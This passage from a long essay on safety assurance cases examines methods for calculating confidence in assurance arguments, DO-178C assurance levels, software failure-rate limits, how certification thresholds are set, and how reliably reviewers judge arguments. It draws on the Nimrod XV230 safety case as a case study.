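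Only two of the techniques came with any empirical support. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments, and the students' answers differed from the formulas' results by roughly one grade on a verbal scale. But the researchers had used the same answers to set the formulas. For the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts had seen a presentation about it but had no data on how well it worked.

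Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong, direct evidence that these techniques give trustworthy results, there was "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, and they accepted that a technique could fail in extreme cases and still be accurate on average, but they argued that nobody had shown this accuracy. Researchers would need to find out whether different analysts get similar answers, whether the answers stay stable across equally good arguments for the same system, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

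### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 paper, revised in 2026, is the most direct reply to the NASA study. They claim their method is "not susceptible" to the counterexamples. Unlike the earlier techniques, it calculates confidence only after other checks and uses different formulas for different kinds of argument step.

Bloomfield and Rushby already required those checks in Assurance 2.0, for logical soundness and for unresolved defeaters. Confidence is calculated only for arguments that pass them.

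Their earlier methods treated every step alike. Suppose a claim depends on twenty subclaims, all of which must be true, and the reviewer has 0.99 confidence in each. Each subclaim then has a 0.01 chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these chances, 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. Confidence in the parent claim is therefore at least 0.80. This *Fréchet bound* holds whether or not the subclaims are related. If they are independent, confidence is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the same underlying mistake would make all twenty false together, it is 0.99.

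Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either the sum of doubts or the product for general use, because in a large argument both give very low confidence in the top claim, almost regardless of the argument's structure. They now choose the formula according to why a step has several subclaims. They apply the main options to three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence |
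|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, where the last two figures assume that the earlier subclaims are true | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.865 |
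| Each gives grounds for the whole claim, but the grounds may overlap completely | The largest confidence | at least 0.90 |
| Each gives independent grounds for the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The third row suits a sequence of events. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) considers a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires someone to detect a new attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline, and Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts sum to 115%, which gives a useless lower bound of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each estimate already assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the estimates gives the exact confidence that all three steps succeed, about 22%.

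The last row applies when two different methods are used to look for the same fault. If testing leaves a doubt of 5%, automated analysis of the code leaves a doubt of 10%, and the two methods miss faults independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result of the step by their confidence in its side-claim, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete.

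### Does the reply work?

This method handles the incomplete hazard list well. It multiplies the 90% confidence in the two listed hazards by the confidence in the side-claim. If confidence in the side-claim is 99.9%, confidence in the system is 89.9%. At 85% it drops to 76.5%, and at 0.1% it drops to 0.09%. In the last case, the argument would already have failed the logical check, because nobody could accept a side-claim they think is almost certainly false.

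Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the hidden bad proof relies entirely on the logical check. They concede that their formulas are "not particularly sensitive" to low confidence in one subclaim among many, but say that a reviewer would have judged the claim about hazard 20 untrue and stopped. That is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but the calculation itself still has the fault that Graydon and Holloway found.

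The logical check also gives only a yes or no for each claim, so it won't catch a claim that is weak but acceptable. Suppose a reviewer assigns a confidence of 0.99 to nineteen of twenty hazard claims and 0.90 to the other, and accepts them all as true. With equal weights, the average is about 0.986. But the claim that the design controls all twenty hazards cannot be more probable than the claim that it controls the weakest one, so its probability is at most 0.90. If the claims are independent, it is about 0.74. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence will reveal weak subclaims, but a reviewer would have to look at each number on the diagram to find this one, because the average at the top is so high.

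If one hazard occurs, and the weights are the probabilities of each hazard being the one, the weighted average of confidence in the subclaims is the probability that the design controls it. A certifier might well want to know that, but it isn't the probability that the parent claim is true, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence. In their own example, they give the subclaims for hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone and all other cases confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and calculate 90.5%. If the parent claim is that the system copes with every case, confidence in it can't exceed 80%.

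They dismiss the objection about dividing hazards as contrived. They argue that if an applicant splits one test campaign into ten, each part provides less confidence than the whole, so the average won't change wildly. That is true of splitting *evidence*, but Graydon and Holloway split a *claim*. Anyone who is 95% confident that the design has eliminated a broad hazard must be at least 95% confident that it has eliminated each narrower hazard within it.

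Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula contains a better answer. Suppose two hazards have equal weights and confidences of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the first hazard into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, and weighting all eleven hazards equally raises the average to 90.9%. If the ten parts instead share the original weight of one half, the average stays at 72.5%. Weights based on risk therefore solve the problem, provided that somebody can justify them.

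The rule for side-claims can also make good evidence reduce confidence. In the example of testing and code analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the reviewer is only 90% confident that the two methods are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, and comment that the second method "adds little". But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because multiplying treats the parent claim as false whenever the side-claim is false. Even if the methods overlapped completely, testing would still provide 95%. Allowing for both possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

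Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to the counterexamples mostly succeeds as a description of a careful procedure. It doesn't meet the larger demand in the NASA study, because they report no trial in which different analysts used the method and no comparison of its results with how systems later performed. They also expect less from the numbers than many earlier authors did. Their main criteria remain logical soundness and the search for defeaters, and they recommend the calculation for comparing arguments or deciding where extra effort would add most confidence. A certifier could accept that advice and still agree with Graydon and Holloway that no calculated figure should decide an approval.

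### Where the numbers come from

All of these methods need someone to supply the initial numbers. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the estimates to assessors and subject experts. Experience can help with familiar methods. The company whose hazard analysis missed something in three of forty products has some basis for a figure of about 0.925, but nobody has such a record for a new technology.

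Small differences in the confidence assigned to subclaims can greatly change the guaranteed minimum confidence in the parent claim. If the parent claim needs all twenty of its subclaims, that minimum is 0.60 when the reviewer holds each subclaim at 0.98, 0.80 at 0.99 and 0.98 at 0.999. To guarantee 0.99 for the parent claim, each subclaim would need 0.9995. Few experts could explain why they chose 0.99 for an engineering judgment rather than 0.98 or 0.9995. Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) were mostly wary of such numbers.

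The choice of formula can matter even more. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table, the same three subclaims give a confidence in the parent claim of anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how the reviewer thinks they support it. An applicant who wanted a high score could describe two similar test campaigns as independent grounds for the same claim. The arithmetic would be correct, so the certifier would have to read the argument to notice the problem.

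The calculation is safer when a certifier works backwards from the confidence they need. They might find, for example, that each of twenty subclaims would have to be 99.95% certain. Even if nobody can measure 99.95%, the certifier then knows that ordinary confidence in each subclaim is not enough, and that the applicant needs fewer essential premises or independent support for the weak ones.

### Verbal grades instead of numbers

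Certus (Diemert and Weber, 2025) is a small programming language in which a reviewer grades evidence in words, on a scale from "zero" through "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" to "certain". The reviewer therefore doesn't have to claim to know whether a confidence is 0.92 or 0.93. Each grade is a *fuzzy set*, meaning a range that values can belong to partially. For example, a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 is fully "high", while 0.55 or 0.85 is only partly so.

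Whoever writes the argument also writes the rules for passing confidence grades up through it. In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, one rule limits the confidence that inspecting the source code can justify in how the software behaves to "high", however good the inspection was. A certifier can read that rule and disagree with it, which is much harder to do with a formula inside a Bayesian network.

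Certus doesn't prevent masking, however. Its one built-in rule for combining any number of premises scores each grade from 0 to 6 and averages the scores. If nineteen hazards are graded "very high" and one "zero", the average is 4.75, which rounds down to "high". An author could write a rule that uses the lowest grade instead, but the certifier would have to check that they had. Diemert and Weber have tried Certus on one fragment of an argument and say that it still needs studies of whether practitioners can use it and trust its results.

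Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, go further and abandon degrees of confidence. They object that a number doesn't show how somebody arrived at it, and that this information is lost as the number moves up the argument. In their method, a claim that rests directly on evidence counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. If the evidence falls short, the reviewer may treat the claim as an assumption, provided someone can reliably enforce it or detect when it fails. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain".

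They apply this to a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts working from the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. As in the logical assessment of Assurance 2.0, that single doubt leaves the top-level claim uncertain. Strong premises therefore can't make up for a weak one, but a slight doubt counts as much as a serious one.

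## How much confidence is enough?

A certifier who trusted the confidence figures that Bloomfield and Rushby calculate would still have to decide whether, say, 96% is enough for an autopilot. Aviation authorities have made decisions like this for decades by tying the demands on software to its assurance level.

### Grading by objectives

DO-178C sets fewer objectives at lower levels and relaxes the demand for *independence*, which roughly means that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* (Rushby, 2017) gives the counts below. The failure rates come from *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009), where Rushby interpolated the rate for hazardous failures from the other two.

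| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | Associated limit on failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None given |

Going from A to B removes only two objectives but twelve independence requirements, so the main difference is who does the checking. Going from C to D removes 36 of the remaining objectives, which is more than half.

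Part of that last drop in the number of objectives reflects a change in the structure of the argument, which a count of objectives doesn't show. Above level D, developers turn the high-level requirements into detailed low-level ones before they write code. For the horn box, a high-level requirement might be that the horn sounds at a certain pressure, and the low-level requirements would cover how often to read the sensor and what to do with an absurd reading. At level D, a reviewer compares the code directly with the high-level requirement. Rushby thinks the intermediate step does more than add evidence, because two short steps are more credible than one long step, unless a machine performs the long one.

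He concludes from the grading that if the case for level A software is compelling, the cases for lower levels must be less compelling or not compelling at all. He writes, "We need some idea what is lost, and a measure of how much", but nobody has supplied an accepted measure.

The previous edition, DO-178B, had 57 objectives at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. If we take the associated failure rates literally, the eight objectives added at level B made software a hundred times less likely to fail, and the one added at level A made it a hundred times less likely again.

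That single objective required stricter test coverage. Suppose the horn should sound if the pressure is low, the aircraft is airborne and nobody has pressed the mute button. At level B, the tests had to produce both outcomes, which takes two tests. At level A, they also had to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four. The extra tests could reveal a mute button that does nothing. But, as Rushby points out, this is completely different from testing that measures failure rates, so there is no way to infer "a hundred times safer" from "four tests instead of two".

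The standard doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. According to Holloway and Graydon, its stated purpose refers to a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements. The good safety record of airliner software is evidence that the full set of objectives is demanding enough, but much weaker evidence about what any one objective contributes.

When relaxing a standard for a lower assurance level, it is usually safer to reduce the required confidence a little for every claim than a lot for one. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, each held with 99% confidence. Adding up the doubts guarantees at least 90% confidence in the conclusion. If the lower level allows 98% for every claim, that minimum falls to 80%. If it instead allows 80% for one claim and keeps the other nine at 99%, the minimum falls to 71%, and even certainty about those nine would raise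 it only to 80%.

### The rule in the Overarching Properties

Only one of the eight constraints on showing the Overarching Properties mentions the development assurance level (DAL). Constraint C.b requires the means of showing that the defined intended behavior is correct and complete to be "commensurate with the DAL".

The constraint settles very little, because it requires a stronger demonstration at higher levels without specifying how strong. Suppose the maker of a level D reading light checks its specification by interviewing two pilots, and the maker of a level A autopilot interviews three. The second demonstration is stronger, but no sensible certifier would accept it, and they would have to reject it on grounds other than the constraint.

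C.b also applies only to Intent. Starting there makes some sense, since mistakes in requirements cause many failures, but a certifier presumably also wants better evidence of Correctness for an autopilot than for a reading light. Holloway expects that applicants who satisfy C.b will also do suitably graded work on the other two properties. If they don't, he proposes deleting C.b and requiring the whole process for ensuring the properties to be commensurate with the DAL. That would extend the requirement to all three properties, but it would not clarify what "commensurate" means.

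He left further detail to the later guide, and Wasson and Holloway left it to case studies. One such study is *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, a 2023 conference paper by Daw, Beecher and Holloway. It contrasts arguments at levels A and D for the control system of an auxiliary power unit, the small engine that supplies an aircraft with power when the main engines are off. The system is a good test because the technology is familiar, so any difficulty should come from grading the arguments by level. Daw and Holloway later cited the study as showing that such arguments scale to systems of different criticality. Their summary doesn't explain how the two arguments differed or what proved hard, though the paper's title suggests that the grading was difficult.

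In principle, an applicant at level D could offer weaker evidence for the same claims, leave out some claims, or use a simpler argument. Weaker evidence is the easiest to defend, because the reasoning still holds and the reviewer only has to accept a less certain premise. Leaving out a necessary claim breaks the argument, and it's hard to see why that should be acceptable just because the product is less dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts to assure a learned system at level A, where there is no established argument to start from.

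An applicant can avoid the problem by borrowing an existing standard. Holloway suggests that a company trying the Overarching Properties for the first time could propose complying with existing guidance as its process for ensuring the properties. The requirements at each level would then be those DO-178C already sets. But this doesn't help where DO-178C works poorly, which is where the Overarching Properties are most useful.

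### Why a failure rate doesn't settle the matter

A regulator can set a number and ask the applicant to meet it. One already exists for catastrophic aircraft failures, and Rushby reconstructs where it comes from. The FAA wants such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures, and each can be allowed a rate of about one per billion hours.

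This is less strict than it sounds. A failure at the limit has a 1% chance of happening in those 10 million hours. If all 100 failures were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be about one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Most failures in a real design are presumably much less likely than the limit allows. The FAA guidance also describes such figures only as "aids to engineering judgment".

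The bigger problem is showing that software meets the target. Software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever circumstances trigger a fault, so its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances arise. Engineers can estimate this by testing the software on inputs drawn at random, with the same frequencies as in real use. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). By the same reasoning as for the drone's 30,000 simulated encounters, 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a billion takes a failure-free run of:

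t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

One copy of the software would take about 342,000 years to run for that long. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 34 years, and none of them could fail in that time. If one did, the developers would repair the fault, and strictly speaking they would then have new software and have to start again.

The figure depends on how much confidence the certifier wants and how the tests are run. Rushby cites Butler and Finelli, who showed that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years. He puts the practical limit of such testing at a failure rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, which engineers have achieved for a nuclear reactor's protection system. The drone example is already at that limit, which is five orders of magnitude short of the target for catastrophic failures.

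One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, which relies on the versions failing independently. If they did, and each failed once in 1,000 uses, all three would fail together only once in a billion uses. But experiments and theory both show that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often they do so brings back the original testing problem.

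A certifier who approves software whose failure could be catastrophic does not rely mainly on measured reliability. Standards such as DO-178C focus on methods for making the software correct, and the certifier must then infer from the software probably being correct that it will almost never fail.

### The probability that software is perfect

Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, suggested a way to make that connection around 2000, and Rushby developed it. They claim that critical software is *possibly perfect*, where perfect means that it will never fail however long people use it. Perfection is stronger than correctness with respect to a specification, because the specification must also be right. In terms of the Overarching Properties, perfection requires Intent as well as Correctness.

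A finished program is either perfect or not, so giving it a probability of perfection may seem odd. One interpretation is to imagine all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem using comparable methods. The probability of perfection is the chance that a program picked at random from this group is perfect. It should rise with better methods and fall with harder problems. This interpretation suits DO-178C quite well, since extra objectives could plausibly increase the proportion of fault-free programs even if nobody can say how they affect an hourly failure rate.

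The chance that a program fails on a given use can't exceed the chance that it is imperfect, because a perfect program never fails. That bound is useless by itself for a target of 1 in a billion, because nobody could be that sure a program is perfect.

The idea is much more useful over the life of a fleet. In the example above, each catastrophic failure had a 1% chance of ever happening. A certifier who is justifiably 99% sure that the software has no fault that could cause the failure has met the same target for the fleet's whole life, without estimating an hourly failure rate. That level of confidence is at least within the range of ordinary human judgment.

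The remaining 1% still matters, since a fault that does exist might cause a failure in the first week. Early service without a failure reduces this concern. Suppose the certifier starts out 99% sure of perfection and the fleet then flies for a year without the failure. To cause a failure in an equally busy second year, a fault would have to be rare enough to cause none in the first and common enough to cause one in the second. If x is the chance that a fault causes no failure in a year, the chance of this combination is x(1 − x), which is never more than a quarter. The chance of a failure in the second year is then at most about a quarter of 1%, however often the fault causes failures. New aircraft enter service in small numbers, so each period of safe flying can support approval for a slightly longer one.

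The weak point is the 99% probability of perfection. Establishing it with 95% confidence from past experience alone would require about 300 comparable programs that had never failed, and an argument that they were comparable. Formal verification (a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification) could raise the probability of perfection a lot for a small program. But Rushby regards wrong requirements as the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and proving that the software meets wrong requirements doesn't prevent those failures.

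Arguing from the probability that a system is perfect fails almost completely for learned systems. The drone's specification allowed one failed manoeuvre in 10,000 encounters, so everybody accepts that the subsystem is imperfect. Its probability of perfection is therefore about zero, and the argument gives no reason for confidence.

Aircraft often pair a complex operational system with a monitor that steps in when it detects danger and is simple enough that it might be perfect. Rushby reports a proof that the chance of the operational system failing can be multiplied by the chance of the monitor being imperfect, although two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied this way. If the first chance is 1 in 100,000 and the second is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the pair fails is at most 1 in a billion. He thinks this could justify an existing aviation guideline under which a level C system with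 a level A monitor can count as level A.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the certifier has both right, but a single mistake could make both wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the engineers misunderstood the danger, so that the operational system causes it and the monitor doesn't look for it. The combined figure then can't be better than about one in a million, however good the other numbers are. A certifier should spend more time on that possibility than on whether the monitor's figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

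### Who should set the threshold?

One position is that the certifier should fix the required confidence in advance, as DO-178C in effect does with its objectives. This keeps the predictability and equal treatment of a checklist, but new technology has no agreed objectives, and a required probability is only as good as the methods for calculating it. The certifier could still announce some requirements beforehand, such as how independent the reviewers must be at each level, or which kinds of residual doubt are never acceptable at level A.

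Another approach is to negotiate the threshold, as Daw and Holloway would negotiate the objectives for new technology. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, takes a similar approach. It recommends that an assurance case include and justify the criteria for acceptable performance and for confidence in that performance. Because the threshold is written down, a reviewer can challenge it. The guidance gives no general method for choosing the threshold, and its chapter on proportionality was still in preparation.

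Negotiating how much confidence is enough makes sense when only the applicant understands the technology, but it also lets the applicant, who has the most to gain, propose the threshold first. If the talks continue after the applicant has spent years collecting evidence, the threshold will tend to drift towards whatever the existing evidence supports. The obvious precaution is to agree the threshold before anyone has seen the results, and to publish it so that the next applicant can't privately negotiate a lower one.

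The remaining option is to derive the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the cost of approving a product that should not fly, and R the cost of refusing one that should. If the certifier's probability that the product is good enough is p, approval has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, or equivalently when:

p > A / (A + R)

If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the certifier needs to be about 91% confident to approve, and if it is a thousand times as bad, 99.9% confident. The criminal and civil standards of proof that Holloway and Wasson borrow fit this pattern, since courts treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal but treat errors against either side of a civil dispute as roughly equally bad.

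Assurance levels depend on the worst effect of a failure, which is part of A, but not on R. Ignoring R is reasonable for a new cockpit device, because the aircraft can fly safely without it, but less reasonable when the product would replace something dangerous.

Rushby uses the example of Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. A more autonomous system could have kept the plane flying straight and level by holding pitch and thrust constant, as pilots are instructed to do. Rushby says nobody could certify this as safe because it isn't safe, though it might be safer than handing control to a startled crew. He wonders whether the standard should then be "no worse than human", or whether certifiers should accept much weaker evidence, and says he is looking for ideas.

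SCSC's guidance includes a paper on when an assurance case needs to balance risk against benefit and how to structure that argument. Such an argument is right for Rushby's autopilot, but it would be easy to abuse. Every applicant thinks its product is beneficial, and the passengers who bear the risk are often not the people who get the benefit. Certifiers have the opposite bias, because the public will blame them for a crash they allowed, while hardly anyone will notice a crash that a refused product would have prevented.

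The formula also treats approval as a single yes or no. In practice, the certifier can ask for another test or approve the product for cargo flights only, and either may be better than a final decision on the current evidence. The certifier should probably set the threshold before seeing the case, using rough, public estimates of A and R, and let the applicant challenge them. The certifier would then have a defensible value for A / (A + R), but p would still be a reviewer's judgment.

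## Do reviewers judge assurance arguments reliably?

If two competent reviewers would give the same argument very different values of p, the certifier gains little by setting the threshold carefully.

### How practitioners assess arguments

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real products and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Sixteen had reviewed a case but only five had acted as an approver, so the interviews are better evidence about the people who prepare and check cases than about certifiers.

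One interviewer put the same questions to everyone. Two analysts labelled each passage of the transcripts separately, then met to discuss their differences. They counted how many participants described each way of gaining confidence in a case:

| Method | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Independent or peer review | 19 |
| Searching for defeaters | 12 |
| Comparing the case with a checklist | 9 |
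| Checking each step of the reasoning in turn, much as in iTest | 5 |
| Calculating confidence for a real system | 2 |

The questions were open-ended, except those about numerical methods, so people who didn't mention a method may still use it. But "review" clearly covers a wide range of activities. The five who described checking each step usually contrasted it with reviews that check only spelling or whether a diagram uses its symbols correctly. A certifier told that a case has passed review should ask what kind of review it was.

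One participant's experience suggests that ordinary practice can miss many problems. Their company had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, roughly a dozen of which were hard to fix. Any fresh review might have found some of them.

Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only one had a positive one. Several said that nobody knows whether the methods work. Others thought that a single number hides too much, or that engineers who understand a process well may still be unable to express that understanding as a probability. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system would harm nobody, and then having to prove the 86%. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because people outside the field would trust it.

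These opinions come mostly from people who have never tried the methods on a real system. Of the two who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The other interviewees' doubts agree with what Graydon and Holloway found when they tested the calculations, but the interviews are not separate evidence that the calculations fail.

Practical obstacles affect the other methods too. Thirteen participants mentioned the extra work. An industrial assurance case can have about 500 elements, and one Bayesian method needs two numbers for each, so somebody would have to choose and defend about a thousand. Twelve participants said the available guidance was inadequate, and ten found it hard to interpret a numerical result, such as whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system. Nine worried that different assessors would reach different results, and nine saw no way to tell whether an assessment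 was trustworthy.

Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but only six described using the results to support a decision to deploy. Most used them to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the product. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The study also relied on participants' accounts of their own reviews, which can't show how often those reviews were correct.

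### Do two reviewers find the same flaws?

A better test is to give several people the same argument and compare what they find. Such studies are hard to arrange because companies rarely release their assurance cases. Diemert, Shortt and Weber give this as the main reason there is so little empirical work on assurance cases.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) reviewed three safety cases that were already public for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two were preliminary cases from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported flying aircraft closer together vertically, and the other concerned managing all of its members' airspace as a single system. The third case argued that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. Two members of the team read each case separately and marked any reasoning they thought was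 faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a joint list.

| Safety case | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B | Found by both | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(Reviewer A marked a third flaw in the waste case, but the two later agreed that the reasoning was sound.)

In the first case, the reviewers agreed on only 4 of 29 flaws, or 14%. That figure depends heavily on how we count, because 15 of the 29 were instances of the same bad inference. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked a few and ignored the rest. If we credit A with all 15, the overlap rises to 52%. If we count the repeated inference as a single flaw, there are 15 flaws and the reviewers agreed on only one.

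We can estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed in the airspace case with the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. A found 10 flaws and B found 8, including 4 that A also found, which suggests a total of about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they found 14 different flaws, so perhaps six more remained in the two-page argument. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

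The reviewers seem to have differed mostly in what they noticed, since they later agreed on a joint list. Discussion also increased agreement between the two analysts in the interview study, from 57% of their detailed labels to 97%. But agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, because one person may have persuaded the other of a mistake.

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more of the flaws, not to measure consistency. Both reviewers belonged to the research team, neither was an expert in the systems concerned, and neither had to decide whether to approve anything. Nobody knew the true number of flaws, so the study can't provide an error rate. It does show that two people with some knowledge of logic can read the same short argument and list quite different objections.

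### What the flaws looked like

Many of the flaws were simple. In the vertical separation case, one claim was that there was enough evidence of the validity of the flight crew training design. Three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. A reviewer who asked iTest's question about relevance would have rejected them.

The argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both reviewers objected that it ignored handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions, which could fail even if each region followed its own rules.

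The waste case was the most convincing of the three, although it contained no evidence for its claim that uncertainties were treated pessimistically. It also relied on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to study, and the team thought it should have listed some of the rejected scenarios, with reasons.

Greenwell and colleagues used these cases and five general catalogues of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies for people with no training in logic. They grouped the fallacies by the kind of argument in which they occur, so a reviewer checking a statistical argument can turn directly to errors such as an unrepresentative sample. They planned controlled trials to test whether students and engineers who had the list recognised bad arguments better than those who did not. The list is a sensible aid, but its benefit is unknown without results from such trials.

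They left out wishful thinking because a safety argument is unlikely to state openly that a claim is true because its author wants it to be. That is reasonable for a catalogue of what arguments state, but wishful thinking can affect a safety case without being stated in it.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a fire broke out on the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach. All 14 people on board died. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the military inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and come into contact with a hot air duct.

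The Nimrod had a safety case, finished only 18 months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

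The case was supposed to identify the ways the aircraft could cause harm and show that somebody had dealt with each. The review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the kind of fire that destroyed XV230, was among the unfinished ones. So the argument for the aircraft's safety depended on the hazards being under control, but the case's own records showed that they weren't.

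Several people could have noticed this:

- BAE Systems knew how much was unfinished but did not disclose it when it handed over its work in 2004.
- The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and the officer who signed off the case failed to check it properly.
- The project team never properly appointed QinetiQ as independent safety adviser, and QinetiQ did not ask the questions that would have exposed the gaps.

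In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review treats this as a missed opportunity to recognise the danger.

*The Nimrod Review* puts much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that have little reason to look for dangers. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* likens the work to archaeology, because engineers searched old documents for proof of safety instead of looking for gaps. The ministry was also cutting budgets and reorganising itself while it asked more of the fleet.

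Thirty years of flying was much weaker evidence than people assumed. Even if the fleet had had no fires of this kind in that time, the certifier could be only 95% confident that they happen less than about once every ten years, by the calculation that gave 3 billion hours for flight software. This also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and an ageing aircraft that leaks more fuel, or refuels in the air more often, may be more dangerous than it was.

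The Nimrod accident shows that several organisations can each take part in reviewing a safety case without any of them checking it. It was easy to see that a large share of the hazards were open, and a reviewer who applied the SPRY questions to the top few claims would have found the problem within days. The accident is therefore better evidence that people may not try to judge safety arguments than that they cannot, although it is sometimes cited as proof that they cannot. It is weak evidence of how well a diligent reviewer would handle a difficult argument, such as one about a learned system.

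BAE Systems accepted that it had made errors in the safety work and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks failures like Nimrod are inherent in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) warned that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. A regulator who reads the resulting document may adopt the same point of view, even though the regulator's job is to challenge the applicant.

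Leveson defended a different approach, in which applicants follow a required process, in a 2014 thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for safety engineers. Leveson argued that this approach is not subject to confirmation bias, because the applicant does not select what to show the regulator.

A passed test is weaker evidence when the maker chooses which result to submit. Suppose the maker of a horn box can choose from five kinds of test. A faulty box has a 20% chance of passing each one, and a working box has a 90% chance. If the authority names one test in advance, a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a working box as from a faulty one. If the maker can instead try all five and submit whichever goes well, a faulty box has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of producing at least one pass, assuming that the tests are independent. A working box almost always produces one, so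 a pass is now only about 1.5 times as likely from a working box, even though the certifier sees the same report.

A fixed process removes this kind of selection but can still be biased in other ways. An engineer who believes the product is safe may rush a required review. *The Nimrod Review* criticized the work on the safety case for becoming a "tickbox" exercise, which is a familiar failing of fixed processes too. An applicant can keep using arguments and still remove most of the selection by agreeing with the certifier beforehand on which tests it will run and reporting all the results.

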